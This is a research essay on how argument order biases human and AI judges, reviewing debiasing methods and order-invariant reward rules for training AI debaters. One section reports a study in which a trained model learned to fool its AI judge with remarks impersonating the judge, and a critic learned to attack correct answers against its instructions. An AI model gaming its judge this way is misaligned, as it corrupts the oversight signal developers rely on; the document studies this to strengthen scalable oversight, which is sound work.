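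Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and conclude that it encourages self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their answer, and have a legitimate reason to ask. In *Government Executive* (2017), Tetlock gives a shorter version of these conditions and says that most forms of accountability don't help.

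The effect of accountability also depends on the kind of bias, according to Lerner and Tetlock's later chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003). Accountability reduces bias that comes from inattention, as primacy often does. It has no effect when people lack the knowledge they would need to avoid the error, such as a rule of probability. It makes bias worse when people are already using information they should leave out.

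### Effort, rewards and time

Accountability differs from caring more about a task. Tetlock and colleagues mention research in which making a task seem more important made people more overconfident, while accountability made them less so. This supports the guess that interest and accountability lead to different kinds of effort, with different effects on primacy.

Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund reported in 1983 that time pressure strengthened primacy and anchoring, and that both weakened when people expected someone to evaluate their answers. But Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found in 1996 that neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning that described the effect and its direction reduced anchoring.

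Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Kruglanski and Freund's anchoring task involved the probabilities of compound events, which people can calculate. For example, if someone draws a marble seven times from a bag that is 90% red, putting it back each time, people tend to overestimate the chance that all seven will be red because they start from 90%. With effort, they can calculate that 0.9⁷ is about 48%. Wilson's participants had to estimate quantities that they could not work out, however hard they tried. Judges cannot calculate a fair fine either, so paying them more for careful work is unlikely to protect them from an anchor.

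Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir's *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003) found that people who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible to framing as anyone else when they saw only one wording, but answered more consistently than others when they saw both. Thinking hard seems to help only when people can see an inconsistency to remove, which fits the evidence that competing frames weaken each other. This may also explain why a general instruction to reflect did not help the philosophers, who gave their first answer before seeing the other case.

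### Warnings, training and scoring

Courts often rely on warnings to reduce these effects. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 others a criminal one. All of them first watched a 20-minute video for Wisconsin jurors that asked viewers not to reach hasty conclusions. They still interpreted new evidence in favour of whichever side they were leaning towards. The video didn't prevent this distortion, but the experiment can't show whether the video reduced it, because everyone watched it.

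Longer training has worked better. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games and videos that taught people about several biases, including anchoring and the tendency to look for confirming evidence. The games reduced people's bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later, and the videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. To look for an effect outside the laboratory, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then gave 290 graduate students a business case that did not mention bias. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely than those who had not to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. The timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first.

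Neither project addressed the order of arguments, and practice did not remove recency effects in earlier experiments on belief updating. People can learn to search for disconfirming evidence, but it is less clear what skill would stop them from giving the last argument too much weight.

Structured scoring makes fewer demands on the judge. She rates each consideration on a fixed list separately and forms an overall view only at the end. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommended this in 2019 for large business decisions. It might reduce coherence shifts, because a judge who rates an argument on its own has no emerging verdict to fit it to.

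For this to work, the judge would have to make her ratings before she hears the whole case and then keep to them. Postponing the verdict isn't enough, since students' ratings in Simon and colleagues' study drifted even when they were told to delay their verdict. But fixed ratings also stop her from noticing real connections. For example, a short menu becomes a good sign once she learns that the restaurant uses only fresh ingredients.

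In American federal courts, judges consult an advisory table that combines 43 offence levels with six categories of criminal history to give a sentencing range in months. This should reduce arbitrary differences between judges. But all of them see the range before they decide, so it may act as an anchor, as legal limits on damages do. If the table is too harsh for some offence, careful scoring will make the sentences consistently too harsh.

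### What an opponent adds

AI debate resembles the procedure of considering the opposite, because each side gives the judge reasons against the other's case. It has one advantage over the laboratory version, which is that the judge doesn't have to think of the reasons herself. If a debater trained to win can offer only two weak objections to a car ban, the judge can reasonably infer that few strong ones exist. A student who can't think of a tenth way for the Gurkhas to win isn't justified in making the same inference about the Gurkhas' chances.

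However, people can hear the opposite case without considering the opposite. In 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence for both sides and still trusted whichever study agreed with them. The 1984 instruction asked people to apply the same standard to the evidence for both sides. Bob can ask the judge whether she would have accepted Alice's survey if it had found losses, but he has no reason to point out a double standard that favours him.

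Arguing the other side doesn't stop coherence shifts either, at least when jurors do it for themselves. In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) randomised the order of the evidence for 306 mock jurors and found that each juror's ratings drifted towards their early leaning. Asking jurors to play devil's advocate while considering each piece of evidence did not reduce the drift, and neither did asking them to justify their decisions. They were not aware that their ratings had changed, so they had no reason to correct them. In another of Carbone's experiments, jurors who acquitted the defendant drifted slightly less if they read the defence's case immediately after the prosecution's rather than after a delay. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is consistent with the example of the judge with two end points, who does better when she has no time to reflect between the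 speeches.

In a debate, an opponent cannot undo the effect of speaking order, or of a number or description that both sides accept. Instructions to the judge are unlikely to remove these effects, so reducing them calls for changes to the debate itself.

| Method | Effect addressed | Size of reduction | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a few reasons against a number | Anchoring | Two-thirds among car experts | Can overshoot, or move people away from a correct number |
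| Asking whether opposite results would be as convincing | Biased assimilation | Greater than from telling people to be fair | A similar devil's-advocate exercise did not stop coherence shifts |
| Listing ten or more reasons | Hindsight bias | None; the bias roughly doubled | People take the difficulty as evidence for their first view |
| Announcing accountability before the evidence | Primacy | Complete in Tetlock's 1983 experiment | People defend positions already taken, conform to known views and use irrelevant details |
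| Prizes and warnings | Anchoring | None | People don't know how far to adjust |
| Less time pressure and an expectation of evaluation | Primacy and anchoring | Both effects weaker; no typical size established | May not help with numbers that people can't calculate |
| Thinking harder | Framing | None when people see one wording | People don't notice the inconsistency |
| Training games and videos | Anchoring, confirmation bias and others | At least 19% to 32% immediately afterwards | Practice at belief updating left recency in place |
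| Scoring each argument separately | Coherence shifts | Not established | Ignores real connections, and a scoring table can act as an anchor |

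## Training targets that do not depend on argument order

Instructions to judges remove little of the effect of speaking order, so a developer may do better to change how verdicts become rewards. Suppose Alice argues for a car ban and Bob argues against it, and each earns a reward equal to the share of judges who side with them. If 70% of judges choose the ban when Alice speaks first and 45% choose it when she speaks second, the order gap is 25 points.

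If the developer only runs the debate with Alice first, Alice earns 0.70 and Bob 0.30. *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a study of AI models that judge pairs of responses, splits such results into two parts. One is a preference for an answer, q, which follows the answer wherever it appears. The other is a preference for a place, b, which stays with the place. Measured as Alice's lead over an even split, in percentage points, they give:

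- Alice first: q + b = 70 − 50 = 20
- Alice second: q − b = 45 − 50 = −5

The solution is q = 7.5 and b = 12.5, so 7.5 points of Alice's 20-point lead in the only debate the developer ran come from her case and 12.5 from speaking first. Judges may also have poor reasons for the 7.5 points, but those points don't depend on who speaks first.

How much harm this does depends on how the developer orders the arguments. If the side that supports a proposal always goes first, training rewards the system for supporting proposals, and it will learn to recommend them too often.

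### Rules for combining two orders

An *order-invariant target* is a training target whose value stays the same when the speaking order changes. Let p₁ be the share of judges who choose Alice's answer when she speaks first, and p₂ the share when she speaks second. Changing the order only swaps p₁ and p₂, so any rule that treats the two numbers alike is order-invariant. Three such rules are:

- *Average:* Alice earns (p₁ + p₂)/2, and Bob earns the rest.
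- *Worse order:* each debater earns the lower of their two shares, so Alice earns min(p₁, p₂) and Bob earns min(1 − p₁, 1 − p₂).
- *Tie on a flip:* Alice earns 1 if both shares are above one half, 0 if both are below, and ½ otherwise. Bob earns the rest.

| Rule | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|
| One order, Alice first | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One order, Alice second | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.425 |
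| Worse order | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Tie on a flip | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging is common practice with AI judges, and a developer who runs many debates doesn't have to run each one twice. If a coin decides who opens, Alice's expected reward is ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.575, the same as the average. However, averaging only ensures that neither answer gets the better place more often. An agent will still earn more if it learns to refute its opponent in advance when it opens and to leave a strong last impression when it closes.

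The worse-order rule is an invented illustration. Its two rewards always add up to 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.75 here, so neither debater receives the 0.25 order gap. Both debaters therefore gain from arguments that work equally well in either order. But the game is no longer zero-sum, and Irving and colleagues' case for debate relies on one agent's loss being the other's gain. Two agents could also shrink the gap by making speeches too dull to change the judges' initial opinions.

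The developer could make the two rewards sum to 1 again by giving Alice 0.45 and Bob 0.55. This puts the burden of proof on Alice. That may be what a city wants when one side proposes a change, but it is arbitrary when the two answers have equal standing. If the developer put the burden on Bob, he would get 0.30 and Alice 0.70, so the choice of who bears the burden would decide the winner.

### Ties, abstentions and simultaneous openings

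*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends evaluating each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree. With a single judge, this is equivalent to averaging the two verdicts, because one win and one loss average to a half. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a system that picks a winner at random when the orders disagree, which gives the same expected reward but adds noise.

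Discarding debates in which the two verdicts disagree changes the reward. Suppose an AI judge votes independently in the two orders, with the probabilities from the example. It chooses Alice both times in 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% of debates and Bob both times in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. If the developer keeps only these debates, Alice wins 31.5 out of every 48, or about 66%. This gives her a larger lead than averaging does, but it discards the other 52% of debates, probably including many of the closest ones.

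The tie rule in the table depends on the majority of a panel, so rewards change abruptly. If Alice improved her speech enough to raise p₂ from 45% to 49%, her reward would stay the same, but another two percentage points would double it.

A developer could also change the debate so that neither side sees the other's opening before writing its own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this format in every round, showing debaters only the previous rounds, because an earlier study had found that sequential debates favour the second speaker.

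When two debaters write their speeches at the same time, neither has the advantage of knowing what the other has just said. Reading order still has an effect, because a judge reads one speech before the other. One judge in the study, running on the open model Llama, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The researchers presented the speeches in both orders, which turned 100 topics into 200 debates. They didn't have to rewrite anything, because neither speech answered the other speech in the same round. Simultaneous writing therefore works well with averaging judgments over both orders.

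### Fresh judges and their own biases

With human judges, p₁ and p₂ have to come from different groups, because a person can hear a debate for the first time only once. We therefore can't use a rule that requires knowing whether a particular person's verdict flips.

An AI judge can start each reading with no memory of the last, but it may have order biases of its own. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To separate the effect of order from variation between identical prompts, they counted how many verdicts changed when two responses swapped places and subtracted how many changed when they sent the same prompt again.

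Swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in two language models from 2024, and at most 6 in the five from 2026. All eight decision models had a position bias, which was 24 in 100 in one case, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities necessarily removed the bias. This doubled the number of queries and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

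The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when the order of two text summaries determined Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model chose the second summary 87% of the time. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another model that chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments. A developer who mixes several AI judges therefore can't assume their biases cancel out.

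An AI judge with no position bias may still disagree with people. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats this disagreement as a separate problem and corrects it with a limited number of human comparisons. The disagreement matters most on value questions, where the reflective verdict is people's to make and an AI judge only stands in for them.

### What averaging does to a strongly biased judge

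*OSCAR* argues against relying only on averages over the two argument orders. It treats the judge's log-odds as the sum of a quality part and a position part. If the judge prefers the first speaker, a case is more likely to win when it goes first. Averaging its chances of winning in the two orders fully cancels this preference only when both cases are equally good. When one case is better, the average understates the difference.

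Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good speeches 90% of the time, and Alice's speech is good enough to win 73% of the time before an unbiased judge. The biased judge chooses her speech about 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, so she wins about 60% of the time averaged over the two orders. The bias cuts her lead over an even split from 23 points to about 10.

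When two speeches are closely matched, the judge's sensitivity to quality is 1 − D² times that of an unbiased judge, where D is the difference between the chances of picking the first and the second of two equal speeches. Here D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. An agent that slightly improves its argument would gain only about a third as much extra reward as it would from an unbiased judge, and training would be slower or noisier.

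Cai and colleagues estimate the position part separately and remove it. Their model is

logit p = s(A) − s(B) + a × b

where s(A) and s(B) are the judge's scores for the two answers, b is the judge's position effect, and a is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. In the car ban example, the log-odds are 0.85 with Alice first and −0.20 with Alice second. Half their sum is the difference in scores, 0.32, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.52. Turning 0.32 back into a probability gives 58.0%, against an average of 57.5%. For a gap of this size the correction hardly matters, but for the judge who picks the first speech 90% of the time it would restore Alice's 73%.

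The developer can also separate the order effect from the scores without seeing every pair in both orders. For example, a judge might hear the argument for a €100 fine before the one for €200, €200 before €300, and €300 before €100. If the judge tends to choose the first option in all three comparisons, scores alone can't explain it, because they would have to rank €100 above €200, €200 above €300, and €300 above €100. Adding the log-odds of choosing the first option in each comparison cancels the scores and leaves 3b, where b is the advantage of going first.

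Both papers use their models to rank AI systems, so rewarding debaters by the corrected probability would be an extension of their work. This assumes that position adds the same amount to a judge's log-odds in every debate, but the belief-adjustment model predicts that order effects grow with the strength of both arguments. If that is right, the correction needed would change as debaters improve, and a developer would have to keep re-estimating it. Averaging doesn't require the effect of position to be constant.

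### Which turns to swap

A rebuttal makes sense only after the speech it rebuts. Liu and colleagues built six-turn debates from detective stories, with two turns each for setting out the facts, arguing and rebutting. Six turns can be ordered 720 ways, but nearly all of these would put some reply before the speech it answers. An order-invariant target should therefore require only that the judgment stay the same whichever side opens. The opening side determines the rest of the sequence, so there are two orders to compare.

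If the judge reads points that don't answer each other, there are more orders to consider. Four points have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a judge chooses from a list of score descriptions. It makes each option appear equally often in each position, which doesn't require every order.

Four orders are enough to balance the positions of four points: 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each point appears once in every position and comes directly after every other point exactly once. The orders therefore also balance the influence of one point on the next, as long as only neighbours matter. They would not balance an effect that needs three points in a particular sequence.

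### How many judges a small gap needs

Order-invariant rewards don't require the developer to know the size of the gap, but she will want to know whether one exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly this many judges in each order:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 70% and 45%, n is 58. n grows quickly as the gap shrinks, because the gap is squared in the denominator. The other rows of the table assume that opinion is close to evenly divided.

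| Order gap | Judges per order | Judges in total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points (70% and 45%) | 58 | 116 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 |

No developer will hire hundreds of people for every training debate. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges per manipulated debate, which is reasonable for estimating an average across 64 such debates but gives almost no information about any one of them. A developer can also pool judgments across debates. A thousand debates with one judge each, half in each order, would probably be enough to detect an average gap of about 9 points between the two orders. Opposite gaps in different debates would cancel in that average, so the developer would also have to group the debates by topic, length or closeness.

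### Debate training in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *reward hacking* means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. One copy of the trained model, Alice, solves the problem, and another, Bob, criticises her solution. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is 1 − r.

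Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By about 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Bob's effect on peak accuracy was small, so the more useful result is that accuracy held up as training continued.

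In the experiments, debaters also readily exploited whatever the format allowed. In early runs without word limits, Bob's criticisms became much longer and he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited criticisms to 50 to 150 words. In some runs they instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for attacking them and learned to do that instead.

Alice always speaks first in these debates, because Bob has nothing to criticise until she offers a solution. In the two-turn version Bob has the last word, so his success depends on both the quality of his criticism and any advantage from speaking last. When the researchers weakened the judge, giving Alice a rebuttal improved the results. Her rebuttal may have contained useful information, or she may have gained from having the last word, and nobody can swap the turns to find out. In the debate on the car ban, either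 side could open, so a developer could apply the average rule there directly.

Two alternatives to the main design did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing one. Early debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, but those debates had fixed roles, so this result is only weak evidence against rewarding a tie between argument orders.

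Kenton and colleagues summarise other recent work on debate, which has had mixed results. In a similar project on maths, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on reading comprehension questions, assigning half the debaters a wrong answer, and judges became more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. We can't check this on a question like the car ban, which has no answer key.

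All three training projects used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to questions without known answers. They expect that plausible or flattering arguments may be harder to distinguish from sound ones when there is no objective truth to check against.

### Biases that look the same in both orders

Removing order effects from the target leaves every bias that works equally in both orders. A judge who opposes every change to city streets has no order gap, and neither does one who tosses a coin. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The tone stays with the answer in either position, so averaging over both orders would count it as part of the answer's quality. Averaging would also leave the effect of a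 slanted question or of a number that both debaters accept.

Checking only for flipped verdicts can also miss an influence on a judge's confidence. In the same tests, position and three other cues each moved the median decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. A developer who rewards debaters by probability would be rewarding these shifts, so she should average the probabilities rather than only check whether the winner changes.

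### What an average can hide

An average of 57.5% could come from shares of 58% and 57%, a narrow but steady majority for the ban, or from shares of 100% and 15%, where the verdict depends almost entirely on who speaks first. The average rule gives Alice the same reward in both cases.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses AI judges to compare research ideas in both orders, and separately reports the comparisons where the two orders don't give the same winner. A developer of AI debate could do the same with whole panels, using the average result across the two orders for rewards and sending questions with a large gap between orders to people for further deliberation. This is close to what Irving and Askell wanted when reflection doesn't settle a question.

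She might instead regard order-sensitive verdicts as harmless, an argument that is sound for rankings of AI systems but less convincing for policy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that position bias is strongest when two answers are nearly equal, where a flipped verdict does least damage to a ranking. In policy, two well-argued answers about the car ban may be equally persuasive and still have very different consequences for the people who live with the decision.

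### When the order teaches something

Some order effects arise because the arguments are easier to understand in one order than the other. Suppose Alice's case relies on a traffic model, and Bob objects that the model ignores delivery vans. If Bob speaks first, the judge hears an objection to a model nobody has described. She may follow the debate better when Alice opens, and averaging the verdicts from the two orders would then mix a well-informed verdict with a confused one.

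A developer could reduce this problem by giving every judge the same neutral briefing before either side speaks. If the order still changes the verdict, a difference in understanding is less likely to be the reason. Alternatively, the developer could let judges return to both speeches before voting, although they might reread only the one they already favour.

The target should also require invariance to argument order only within a single debate. A judge who has decided ten traffic disputes may judge the eleventh differently because she has learned from them, and the target should not penalize that learning.

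### Standards instead of preferences

All these rules assume that the developer should train towards what judges prefer, after correcting for order effects. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, that preferences change with context, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. If they are right, a judge whose verdict changes with argument order may have no settled preference that averaging could recover.

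Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which could differ from those of other systems. They also criticise current training methods for confusing whether an answer meets a particular norm with whether a person prefers it all things considered.

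A debate judge could assess answers against agreed standards instead of giving a general verdict on the question. For example, a hypothetical city considering a car ban might agree that any system advising its council must state who would bear the costs of a proposal, rely on evidence the council can check, and say where residents' values conflict. The judge would then decide which debater's answer better meets these standards. Two judges who weigh clean air differently could still agree that one debater, Alice, left out the shopkeepers' losses. Argument order would probably influence such a judgment less than a general verdict on the ban, though an experiment would have to confirm this. The standards would not settle whether to ban cars, so the council would make that decision.

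Critics could reply that standards still depend on preferences, because people negotiate them according to what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to *contractualist* approaches, which are based on principles people could agree on despite their different interests, rather than on what each person would like best. Those principles may still favour whoever has the most power in the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as relatively brief and say they don't mean to settle any one thesis.

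Negotiation also has an order, because somebody writes the first draft. The other parties may adjust its terms without asking whether they would have chosen them, much as legal limits on damages can pull awards towards the limit. But the parties have time to compare several drafts, and the standard they agree on applies equally whichever debater speaks first.
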